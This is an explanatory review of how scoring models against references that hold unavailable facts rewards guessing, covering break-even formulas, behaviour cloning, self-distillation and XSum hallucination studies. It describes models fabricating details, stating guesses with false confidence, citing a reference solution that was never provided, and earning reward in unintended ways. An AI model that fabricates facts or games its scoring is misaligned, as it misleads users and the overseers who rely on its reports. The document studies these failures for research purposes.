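# How grading against facts a model could not have known teaches it to fabricate

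## What the model sees, what the grader sees, and when a guess pays

Developers train and test language models largely by comparing their output with a reference, a text or answer that someone wrote in advance for each input. The closer the output is to the reference, the better the model scores. This works well when the model could have worked out the reference from the information it had, but often it could not have. The person who wrote the reference may have attended the event or seen the patient's earlier scans, and included details the model had no access to. If a matching detail earns credit and a missing one earns nothing, the model scores best by guessing a plausible detail and stating it as fact. Researchers usually call such output "hallucination", a term that also covers several other kinds of error.

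Suppose a photographer uploads a picture of a couple on the steps of a stone church and captions it "A wedding in Leeds". A captioning model has to describe the picture, but nothing in it shows the town. The picture is the model's input, and the photographer's caption is the reference. The grader, which may be a person, a few lines of code or another model, compares the model's output with the reference. A match score is any reward or metric that rises when the two agree, whether it counts shared words or marks the output right or wrong.

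A model that writes "A wedding outside a stone church" stays faithful, meaning the input supports everything in the output. It also abstains on the town, since leaving out an unsupported detail counts as abstention just as "I don't know" does. A model that writes "A wedding in Leeds" without any grounds for it has fabricated the town, even though the guess is right.

Most such models learn by likelihood training, in which the developer adjusts the model to give high probability to each word of the reference text. Suppose the training data include a hundred photographs that the model cannot tell apart, forty from Leeds, thirty from York and thirty from Bradford, and every caption correctly names the town. After the words "A wedding in", the trained model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.4 and the other two towns 0.3 each, because any other split would make the hundred captions less probable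 as a whole. Those proportions are correct, but when the model captions a new photograph of this sort, it names a town without expressing doubt and is usually wrong. If it draws the town at random from those probabilities, it is right 34 times in a hundred (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). If it always takes the most probable word, it writes "Leeds" every time and is right 40 times in a hundred.

The model also learns how often to name a town by imitating photographers who had more information than it does. If only sixty of the hundred photographers had named one, a model sampling from its probabilities would name a town in about sixty captions out of a hundred, whether or not the picture gives any clue.

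### Three ways a fact can be out of reach

In the wedding picture example, the town was never in the input. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with short biographies. They call a reference "divergent" when it contains information that the paired table does not support, a term still in use. A better model would not fix the problem in the wedding example, so somebody has to add the town to the input, remove it from the reference or change how the output is scored.

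If the photograph also showed a small noticeboard beside the church door, with the word "Leeds" legible in the original file, the fact would be in the input, and a person checking the caption against the photograph would pass it. But the captioning model may not be able to read the word, because a component called a vision encoder first reduces the picture to a fixed size and turns it into a list of numbers, and small lettering can be lost. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, traced many invented objects in captions to this loss. They argue that when a training caption names an object the encoder cannot pick out, the model learns to associate the word with the caption's other words and with nothing in the image, and later uses those associations to "guess". As part of their evidence, they raised the input resolution from 112 to 336 pixels a side, and the model invented fewer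 objects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, describe the same mismatch when the captions come from another model that can make out finer detail.

The noticeboard might also survive encoding but give only the name of the church. Anyone who knew the church would know the town, but a model cannot make that connection if the name was missing from its training data, or appeared once and was not retained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use birthdays as their standard case, because no pattern links a person's name to a date. They analyze errors after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. For a simplified setting, they prove that the error rate on arbitrary facts of this type is at least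 roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. More training text or a search tool can fill this gap, but neither can recover a location that nobody wrote down.

A wrong town name looks the same in the output whichever of these causes produced it, so a developer could waste effort improving the encoder to recover a detail that was never in the picture.

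Some cases are harder to classify because the input lacks a fact that the model learned earlier. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example from a summariser called BART. The news article mentions only a "Mr Juncker", but the summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", correctly adding his title and first name. Such an addition is usually called an extrinsic hallucination, meaning content that a reader cannot infer from the input, while an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the input. (Kalai and colleagues, in an earlier paper, instead apply "extrinsic" to output that contradicts the training data or the outside world.) It would be odd to call the addition a fabrication, because the model had presumably learned who Mr Juncker was from other text. For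 the incentive to guess, a fact is unavailable only if the model can get it neither from its input nor from what it learned earlier.

Faithfulness and truth are therefore separate properties. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. Researchers have not agreed on whether summaries should add true information that is not in the source, as *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) notes. Cao and colleagues favour allowing such additions because background knowledge often helps the reader.

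Cao and colleagues also labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries. Of these, 15.5% were true but unsupported by the article, and a further 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. So about half of the unsupported details were correct. Checking them against the world cannot show how many came from information the model had learned, because a guess can also be correct. The captioner that always writes "Leeds" is right 40 times in a hundred but has no information about any of the weddings. The model's own probabilities give some help, since they observed that the summariser had given many of the unsupported details a low probability.

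### The break-even probability

Whether naming the town raises the expected score depends on the scoring scheme and on p, the probability that the guess matches the reference. Let a match earn 1 point, let a wrong claim cost a penalty c, and let abstaining earn a credit a. A guess earns 1 with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so it beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p)c > a.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > a + c, and therefore

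p > (a + c) / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, where a = 0 and c = 0, it is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this for benchmarks. The break-even probability is one half when a = 0 and c = 1, and 0.3 when a = 0.3 and c = 0. As the term is used here, a scheme offers abstention credit whenever abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer (a > −c), so it can do this either by penalizing errors or by rewarding abstention.

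The captioner with its 40% chance of being right about Leeds does best to guess under some of these schemes and to abstain under others:

| Scheme | Penalty c | Credit a | Break-even | Expected score, naming Leeds | Score, leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Exam with four choices | 1/3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Credit only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
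| Net score | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Penalty and credit | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Heavy penalty | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0 |

All of them except the third come from actual use. The exam row is the traditional correction for guessing, which *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies to language models. On a question with N choices, a wrong answer scores −1/(N − 1), which puts the break-even at 1/N. Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, and any partial knowledge makes a guess worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists several national exams that penalise wrong answers or once did, including the Indian JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The combination of penalty and credit comes from *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which announces it to models in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the heavy penalty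 to grade assistants that look up documents before they answer, on the view that such a product should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

A penalty for wrong answers and credit for abstaining are interchangeable to some extent. Kalai and colleagues show, as the formula also implies, that a penalty of L with no credit creates the same incentive as a credit of L/(1 + L) with no penalty. A designer can also choose the break-even probability first and then set the scores to match. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a correct answer, deducts τ for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining, so the expected score of answering is p − τ and the break-even probability is τ.

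*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow with the rule that a classifier should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties. Following the rule gives the best score, but a model told about the points will not necessarily follow it. It may misjudge p, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* states as a limitation. The points may also have little effect on what it does. In the experiments of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, raising the stated reward for abstaining barely changed how often models abstained.

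A developer who keeps adjusting a model towards higher scores, or who releases the best-scoring of several candidates, favours guessing whenever it scores better. This happens even if the prompts never state the scoring rule.

Strictly, p is the chance that a guess matches the reference, which is close to but not the same as the chance that the guess is true. If the couple married in Headingley, a district of Leeds, and the reference says Leeds, a strict grader marks "A wedding in Headingley" wrong even though it is true.

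### When the score counts words

Captions, summaries and biographies seldom get a single right-or-wrong mark. Developers mostly score them with automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with its reference. A simple version shows how the incentive works. Let the output have O words and the reference R words, and let M of them match. Precision is M/O, the share of the output that matches, and recall is M/R, the share of the reference that the output covers. Their harmonic mean is the F-score:

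F = 2M / (O + R).

Add one word whose chance of matching is p. The output is now O + 1 words long and the expected number of matches is M + p, so the expected score becomes 2(M + p)/(O + 1 + R). This exceeds the old score when (M + p)(O + R) > M(O + R + 1), which simplifies to p(O + R) > M, and hence to

p > M / (O + R) = F/2.

If M = 10, O = 15 and R = 20, the score is 20/35, or 0.571, and adding a word raises the expected score only if its chance of matching exceeds a threshold of 0.286. A word with a 40% chance raises the expected score to 20.8/36, or 0.578, while a word with a 20% chance lowers it to 0.567. Wrong words therefore reduce the score by making the output longer, but the penalty is mild. Since F cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed one half.

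The threshold for adding a word also falls as the output gets worse. With only 4 matches instead of 10, F is 0.229 and a word with a 12% chance of matching is worth adding, so a weak model gains from guesses that a strong one should leave out. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the same threshold for programs that attach labels to documents. They showed that the decision about one label therefore depends on all the others in the batch. A label with a probability of 0.1 belongs in the answer if it is the likeliest, but not if there are many others at 0.5, because the best achievable F is then close to 2/3 and the threshold close to 1/3. A classifier with no information at all does best by attaching the label to everything.

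For the wedding caption, the single-word calculation understates the incentive to guess, because the model would add "in Leeds", not just "Leeds". Suppose the reference ends with "in" and a town, and the output so far contains no "in". Adding "in Leeds" brings one certain match and one with probability 0.4, which raises the expected score from 0.571 to 22.8/37, or 0.616. Adding "in" and a town that is certainly wrong still raises it to 22/37, or 0.595, because the metric gives credit for the matching "in".

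Some question-answering tests also use an F-score, counting questions instead of words. The F-score for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, combines the share of attempted questions the model got right with the share of all questions it got right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, warns in an appendix that this score encourages guessing whenever the model is at least 50% sure. The derivation above gives a lower threshold, half the current score. A model with 40 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 20 abstentions has an F-score of 0.444, so it can expect to raise its score by answering any skipped question on which it has better than a 22% chance of being right.

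### False labels, misreadings and forecasts

Three related problems are easy to confuse with this one. The most familiar is bad data. If the wedding had taken place in York and the photographer had mistyped the caption, a model trained on it would learn a falsehood, and correcting the caption would fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues (2025) list this among the causes of hallucination as "garbage in, garbage out". The captions in the Leeds example are all true, but the model trained on them would still name the wrong town more often than the right one.

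A model can also misread its input, for example by describing a wooden church when the picture plainly shows a stone one. Further training on the same data tends to correct this kind of error, because the reference and the score both favor the right answer. When the fact isn't available in the input, the same training strengthens the model's habit of supplying one anyway.

Weather forecasters are also graded against something nobody could have known at the time, but they answer with a probability, and a well-chosen scoring rule makes it best to state the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster who believes in a certain distribution maximises the expected score by reporting that distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Such rules have been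 standard in meteorology, economics and psychology since the 1970s.

The Brier score is a common example. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives a form in which a forecast scores twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it gave. In the town example, an honest report of 0.4 for Leeds and 0.3 each for York and Bradford has an expected score of 0.34. A report that puts everything on Leeds scores 1 if the town is Leeds and −1 if it is not, which averages −0.2. Naming Leeds with certainty, which was the best available answer under right-or-wrong marking, therefore does much worse here than admitting the doubt.

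Likelihood training uses a strictly proper rule, since it maximises the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reference text. Shao and colleagues point out that this logarithmic score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of what occurred, which makes it practical for text, where the number of possible outcomes is enormous. In the example, the trained model's internal probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 were exactly right.

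Two problems arise later. The probabilities accurately reflect what a photographer would write next, but photographers write down towns that their pictures do not show. The reader also never sees the probabilities, because the program picks one word, and a 40% chance of Leeds appears on the page as "in Leeds". *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a way to solve the second problem by training a model to write text from which a reader can form probabilities, and then applying a proper scoring rule to the reader's forecasts.

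## Copying an expert who knows more than the learner

The photographers in the wedding example knew which town they were in, and the captioning model learned from them to name towns. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argues that the same thing happens whenever a model learns by copying someone better informed. Behaviour cloning is likelihood training on recordings of what an expert did in each situation. Gao treats training a language model on other people's writing as the same procedure on a larger scale.

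### The argument step by step

Suppose an internet provider trains a support assistant on transcripts of its best technician. Each transcript contains the customer's message, x, and the technician's reply, y. It omits z, the contents of a screen that usually showed the technician which router the customer owned. Of the customers, 70% own model A and 30% own model B, and the two need different reset instructions. On 5% of calls the screen was blank, so the technician asked the customer which router it was.

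Gao's first premise is that the expert acts on a hidden fact, as the technician does. The second is that training fits the learner to y given x alone. The best fit is then the proportion in which each reply followed messages of that kind:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

This is an average of what the expert would do under each value of the hidden fact, weighted by how likely that value is given x. The assistant gives the instructions for model A on 66.5% of calls and those for model B on 28.5%, and asks on the remaining 5%.

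Sampling a reply from this average is equivalent to drawing a value of z at random from p(z | x) and then replying exactly as the technician would have after reading that value on the screen. The assistant in effect invents a screen reading and acts on it. Because the invented reading has no connection with the customer's actual router, the assistant gives the wrong instructions on about 40% of calls, in the technician's assured tone. A more capable learner would only fit the average more closely, and Gao expects even superhuman models trained this way to have the problem.

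So the assistant asks questions only as often as the technician did. On every call it needs to know which router the caller has, but it asks on only one call in twenty.

Adding what's on the screen to the transcript solves the problem for the screen, but a technician also remembers yesterday's outage and recognises a regular caller. Gao points out that if the developer forgets to record one of these things, the model fills in a value at random, and nothing in the output shows that anything was missing.

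The learner can also know more than the expert. If the assistant could tell the router model from a serial number that meant nothing to the technician, it would still ask for the model whenever the technician would have asked. Gao thinks this is less dangerous, though it wastes what the assistant has learned and could lead people to underestimate it.

He adds that this can happen even when the expert has no extra facts. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a learner that is bad at arithmetic will copy, along with the answers, the habit of not using one.

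### Does reinforcement learning correct it?

Gao contrasts behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. He argues that an overconfident agent earns less reward, so training pushes it towards calibration, meaning confidence that matches how often it is right. Whether this happens depends on how much the reward penalises wrong assertions.

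Suppose each call ends after one reply, and the assistant earns 1 point for the right instructions and nothing for wrong ones or for a question. The cloned assistant averages 0.55. Reinforcement learning can raise this to 0.7 by teaching it to give the instructions for model A every time, which removes the few questions it had learned to ask from the technician's example. Asking would become the better reply only if a wrong answer lost more than 2⅓ points, because the break-even probability would then exceed 0.7.

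Gao's claim holds up better when the conversation continues. If the customer answers the question and the assistant then earns its point, guessing scores 0.3 points less on average than asking, even with no explicit penalty. An agent that can ask and then act on the reply therefore has a reason to ask, but a model that writes a single caption or summary does not. Even a well-chosen penalty only teaches the model when to answer. It does not ensure that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

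Gao has reservations about reinforcement learning too, because a model may earn reward in ways its designers did not intend. Developers often limit this with a penalty for drifting from the cloned model, but the usual penalty penalizes correcting overconfidence as much as any other change. He suggests looking for a penalty that is small for such corrections, but does not give a method.

### Poisoned doors

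More than a year before Gao's post, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, described a small game in which an agent that copies a better-informed expert can end up with a negative score. The agent chooses among N doors. The first door opens with a code that is the same in every round, and opening it earns 1 point. One of the other doors earns 2 points, and the rest lose 2. The position of the 2-point door changes at random, but the expert can see where it is and earns 2 points every round.

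The imitator sees only the doors. In the expert's recordings each unlocked door is the right one equally often, so the imitator learns to open one of the N − 1 at random. One of them pays 2 and the other N − 2 pay −2, which gives an average of

[2 − 2(N − 2)] / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3) / (N − 1).

This agrees with the formula that Weihs and colleagues give. The imitator loses two thirds of a point per round with four doors and about 1.56 points with ten. With three doors it breaks even, but it could have earned 1 point per round by choosing the coded door.

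Like "I don't know", the coded door is a safe choice the expert never has to make, so the recordings contain no example of it. It is harder to learn, however, because the agent must find the code by trial and error, whereas a language model can already write "I don't know". A later round of reinforcement learning doesn't correct the imitator because the agent would have to unlearn the habit of opening unlocked doors and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Weihs and colleagues conclude that skipping the imitation is strictly better in this game.

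They also prove a general result, "policy averaging", that the imitator's action probabilities are the average of the expert's over all the states that look the same to the imitator. This is Gao's formula. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only a short way. It should pick a direction and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the expert can see the goal and walks straight to it, so the imitator learns to step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end.

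One remedy, called ADVISOR, has the learner copy the expert only where the learner has enough information to do so. A second network tries to predict the expert's action from what the learner can see. Where it succeeds with confidence, training relies on imitation, and elsewhere it relies mainly on reward. The paper reports tests on thirteen tasks, including navigation in simulated homes, in which ADVISOR outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed mixtures of the two. ADVISOR still needs a reward that makes the safe option worth finding.

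### When the model treats its guess as evidence

A second error can follow the guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize is, correctly gives each box a probability of one half. But every box opened in the recordings contained a prize, so if the model then picks box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true chance is still one half.

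Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, because the expert knew, but the model's own choice is not. They propose that a model treat its own actions as interventions, written do(a) in the theory of causality. An intervention affects what happens next but is not evidence about what was already true. If z is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, then P(z = a | a) = 1, whereas P(z = a | do(a)) = 1/2.

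They simulated the difference with a slot machine that had five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert being imitated pulled the best arm 60% of the time. Each simulated imitator played twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. When imitators treated their past pulls as evidence, two out of three settled on a wrong arm, and one of them pulled it nineteen times. When they treated their past pulls as interventions, all three were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs of each kind illustrate the effect but are too few to measure how often it occurs.

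Language models are vulnerable to this error because they predict each word from the context, which includes the words they have already written. Once the support assistant has guessed the model and written "On your model A", the rest of the reply describes model A's lights and menus, as the technician's replies did.

Ortega and colleagues train this error away with a method they call counterfactual teaching. The learner acts, and the expert is then asked what the expert would have done at that point. The learner's loss depends on how much probability it gave to the expert's choice, but its own choice stays in the history. Since the choices in that history no longer come from someone who knew the hidden fact, the learner stops treating them as evidence about that fact.

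This remedy requires an expert who is available during training. Recordings are not enough, however many there are, because once the learner departs from what the expert did, no recording shows how that same situation would have continued. The trained agent also still begins by guessing the hidden fact at random and acting on that guess. This works well at the slot machine, where the agent can use poor payouts to correct a bad guess, but a model that writes one caption gets no such feedback.

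### Teachers that have seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation, a training method much like counterfactual teaching, became popular for language models in 2026. It uses one model as both student and teacher. The student copy receives a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher copy receives the same problem plus extra information, typically a worked solution. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher only gives its probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, Robert and Qader (2026) put the number of works in the field at more than two hundred.

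Gao's formula reappears in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, where Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove that the best possible student matches the teacher's predictions averaged over the solutions the teacher might have been shown. The proof assumes the forward KL divergence, the measure of mismatch that likelihood training minimises. Some of the experiments below use other measures. Robert and Qader explain that the reverse KL pushes the student to settle on one of the teacher's options instead of covering them all.

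The method was first used in mathematics, where the solution follows from the problem. The student there is more like Gao's learner, which lacked the expert's mental arithmetic, than like the captioner, which could never have worked out the town.

#### Lost expressions of doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, first measured how seeing the solution changes a model's writing. They took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between an eighth and a half of the time, and counted how often its responses used ten hedging words, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". The model used an average of 182.5 of these words per response without the solution and 8.8 with the full solution in its prompt. Its responses also shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

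They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses it had written while it could see the solution. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. After fine-tuning on 800 correct responses it had written without help, its accuracy was 51.0%. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the larger drop came from how the model had reached them.

On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. It reduced the average number of expressions of uncertainty per response from 21.4 to 9.2, as counted by GPT-5.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, raised the average to 24.4. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% under self-distillation and rose slightly under reinforcement learning. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped only a little.

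To test whether the missing doubt caused the drop in accuracy, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on hedging words. Accuracy fell again, though by less. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a related test in which a Qwen model trained on correct solutions it had written under an instruction to express no doubt. Its AIME score fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. That is a difference of only two questions out of thirty, and Robert and Qader warn that scores can vary by up to fifteen points between random seeds. The fall from 54.8% to 20.2% is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since the same model also fell from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500, a much larger test.

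In chemistry, self-distillation shortened the answers and accuracy improved. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to the variety of problems. The chemistry test used the same six question types as the training data, whereas the mathematics tests required the model to handle unfamiliar problems. Hedging words in a chain of reasoning also serve a different purpose from an "I don't know" addressed to the reader. "Wait" often marks the point where a model goes back to check a step, so losing it can reduce accuracy whether or not the final answer sounds overconfident.

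#### Stated confidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested confidence more directly by having models write a number for it after each answer. They compared two models before and after a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees an expert demonstration:

| Model and task | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7% → 97.2% | 31.0% → 49.1% | 58.7 → 48.1 |
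| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% → 99.6% | 64.7% → 67.6% | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 83.1% → 88.2% | 33.8% → 45.2% | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% → 98.1% | 54.4% → 67.6% | 36.7 → 30.5 |

Confidence rose in every row, as expected when a model copies a teacher that can see the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the overconfidence as getting worse, but by their own measure, confidence minus accuracy, it shrank every time because accuracy rose more. In some cases, confidence did become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because the model now reported close to full confidence in nearly every answer. For Olmo on the same task, that chance rose.

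The remedy replaces the teacher's near-certainty, which the student has no grounds for, with the student's own success rate over several attempts at each problem. The student then learns that rate as its confidence. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this reduced the gap from 32 points to slightly below zero, and accuracy rose to 70.6%. On science questions, it left the model underconfident by 11.8 points. The method requires about eight attempts per problem and a way to check answers automatically.

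#### Citing a solution that isn't there

Some students go further and write as if they had the solution in front of them. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Self-Distilled RLVR* from a model that reads images and text. The model was working on a statistics problem, and its prompt contained no reference solution. It nevertheless wrote that "the reference solution" used nine values, and adopted that number. Later it wrote that the reference solution gave the answer "No", which contradicted its own calculation, and began to reconsider. This is fabrication in the strict sense, and the averaging formula can explain it. If the teacher tends to mention the solution whichever one it sees, then mentioning a solution is also likely under the average of its predictions.

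Such references became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. In Yang and colleagues' method, whether training makes an attempt more or less likely depends on a reward for the correct final answer, and the teacher affects only how strongly each token counts. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 51.5% for the untrained model, 52.5% after self-distillation and 56.2% with their method.

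This kind of leakage is not inevitable. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that on TauBench, a test for agents that use software tools, the share of responses that leaked the teacher's information did not rise during training.

Hossain and colleagues studied where in the training data the teacher's extra information matters. They cut the student's attempts off partway and had the same model continue from that point both with the solution, as the teacher, and without it, as the student. On attempts that had originally failed, their smallest model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. Yet about 70% of ordinary self-distillation uses attempts that never reach a correct answer, where the student has the least chance of reproducing what the teacher does.

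They therefore trained only on attempts whose final answer was correct, a cruder version of the selection that ADVISOR makes. Ordinary self-distillation improved the smallest of their three models by 3.05 points and the largest by only 0.14, while the selective version gained between 3.2 and 3.8 points at every size. The selective version also required no worked solutions, but the student had to write eight attempts at each problem and learned almost nothing from problems it never solved.

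## News summaries: the XSum dataset

A BBC news article usually opens with one sentence that sums up the story, and the journalist writes the rest for readers who have already seen that sentence. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, used these opening sentences to build XSum (short for "extreme summarization"), a dataset for training and testing summarisers. They collected 226,711 archived articles from 2010 to 2017, removed the opening sentence from each and made it the reference summary of the remaining text. A model reads that text, which averages 431 words, and has to produce the missing sentence, which averages 23.

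Facts that the journalist gave only in the opening sentence are therefore missing from the input. In one article, the opening sentence announces that Zac Goldsmith will stand for the Conservatives in the 2016 London mayoral election. The rest covers his victory in the party's ballot, his record and his likely Labour opponent, but never gives the year of the election. A summary without "2016" matches one fewer word of the opening sentence, although it omits nothing that was in the input.

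Narayan and colleagues designed XSum to require rewriting, because models could score well on earlier news datasets by copying sentences. As evidence that it did, they reported that 36% of the words in XSum's summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for datasets built from CNN and the Daily Mail. They also copied the start of each article as its summary and scored the result with ROUGE-1, an F-score for single words that runs from 0 to 100. The copied text scored 16 on XSum, 29 on CNN and 41 on the Daily Mail. But neither measure distinguishes new words that paraphrase the article from new words that add facts.

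### How much the journalists and the models add

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues gathered five summaries of each of 500 test articles, one by the journalist and four by models. Three trained annotators each marked the words in every summary that the article did not support, as either intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the article, or extrinsic ones, which add to it. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

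| Summary by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist (reference) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |

The models added unsupported content almost as often as the journalists did, as one would expect from models that learned by imitating them. But the journalists knew the facts they were adding. When the annotators looked up the models' hallucinated summaries in Wikipedia and Google, most turned out to be wrong. Even for BertS2S, the best of the four, the paper puts the erroneous share of hallucinations at over 90%. (The figures in the table give 89%.)

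Cao and colleagues found that about half of the unsupported details in BART's XSum summaries were true. This is compatible with the result above because they judged names, places, dates and numbers one at a time, and a single false detail makes a whole summary false. BART is also a stronger summariser than any of these four models.

Maynez and colleagues warn against blaming the references for every error. The models misrepresented the article at least twice as often as the journalists did, which the journalists' additions cannot explain. Training before XSum also made a difference. TranS2S and BertS2S have nearly the same design and learned from the same articles, but BertS2S started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of text. The share of its summaries with hallucinations was 6 percentage points lower than TranS2S's, and more of its summaries were faithful or true. Its hallucination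 rate was still close to that of the references.

These percentages come from models from 2020 or earlier that were trained on XSum. They do not apply to the general-purpose assistants of 2026, which did not learn to summarise from BBC opening sentences alone.

ROUGE scores barely reflect these errors. Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. ROUGE-1 reached 0.197. An entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, reached 0.431 without using the reference. However, a summariser could score well on it by copying the article's first sentence.

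ROUGE can reward a guess, as the Goldsmith article shows. BertS2S wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which the article supports. The summary has 11 words, the reference has 16, and nine match, so ROUGE-1 is 18/27, or 66.7. Adding "2016" would raise the score to 20/28, or 71.4, while adding a wrong year would lower it only to 64.3. By the F/2 rule derived earlier, adding a year raises the expected score whenever the model has a better than one in three chance of being right. PtGen's summary of the same article, in which a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" becomes mayor, still scores 45.7.

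### Why the model writes "midfielder"

*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a short report of a football transfer to trace how a reference leads to fabrication. Without its opening sentence, the report says that a 29-year-old Scot called Graham, formerly of Hibs, has signed a two-year contract with "the Gloucestershire outfit". The reference says that Cheltenham Town, a League Two club, have signed the Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer. BART's summary says that Cheltenham have signed the Hibernian midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season.

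BART got the first name, the position and the terms wrong. The report gives neither the first name nor the position, so those two are guesses. It does give the length of the contract, so the loan is a misreading. BART also correctly identified "the Gloucestershire outfit" as Cheltenham Town, although that fact isn't in the report.

King and colleagues call a recurring item such as the player's position a "field". In a sample of 43 XSum summaries of signings, all gave the player's full name, 88% gave the position and 78% the length of the deal. A summariser usually writes with beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial sentences in play and returns one to which the model gives a high probability. If it returned the most probable summary every time, and if a more probable field value always made for a more probable summary, the model would include a field exactly when

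max_v P(field = v | article) > P(field absent | article).

The model writes its best guess for a field whenever that guess is more probable than leaving the field out. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.12 to leaving out the position, as in the sample, and divides the other 0.88 evenly among goalkeeper, defender, midfielder and striker. Each position then gets 0.22, so the model names one, although it will be right only a quarter of the time. With the same 0.12, a field would need at least eight equally likely values before leaving it out became more probable than any one of them. The probability of leaving out the first name is close to zero, so nearly any guess is more probable.

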